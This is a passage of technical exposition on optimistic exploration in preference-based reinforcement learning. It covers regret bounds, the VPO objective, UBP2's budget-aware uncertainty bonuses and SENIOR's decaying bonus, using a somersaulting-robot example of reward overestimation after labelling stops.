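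Wu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total shortfall over T rounds grows only with log T, apart from a factor that depends on the complexity of the possible reward functions, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The proof assumes a new label every round, answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model, and a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. The bonus takes a lot of computation, so they propose a second algorithm that avoids it.

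Another approach builds the optimism into the reward model itself. The VPO method in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* chooses the reward function that minimises

$$\text{loss on the labels} - \alpha J^{*}(R)$$

where J\*(R) is the best result any policy could achieve under that reward, measured relative to a fixed policy. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, this favours the one that promises the most.

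An optimism bonus helps only while new labels are still being collected. Suppose a bonus of 1.5 raises the somersault's score from −1 to +0.5. The robot tries it, labellers compare it with hopping, and both the error and the bonus shrink. If labelling ends before those comparisons, the robot keeps somersaulting for a reward of 0.5. If a somersault is really worth −1, the bonus has caused the kind of overestimation that new labels were supposed to remove.

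*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ties exploration to the label budget. The robot plans using learned models of the reward, the environment and future returns, and adds a bonus for uncertainty in each. It requests labels for pairs of clips with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. When the budget runs out, the robot stops planning with bonuses and follows a policy trained on the learned reward alone. On simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2 succeeded earlier in most cases than methods without these uncertainty bonuses.

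SENIOR's bonus favours positions that are common in the labelled clips but that the robot has rarely visited, rather than rewarding uncertainty about the reward. It shrinks exponentially during training, whether or not labels are still arriving. If an uncertainty bonus followed the same schedule, it could continue after the label budget ran out, and the policy would keep training on inflated rewards that nobody would check.
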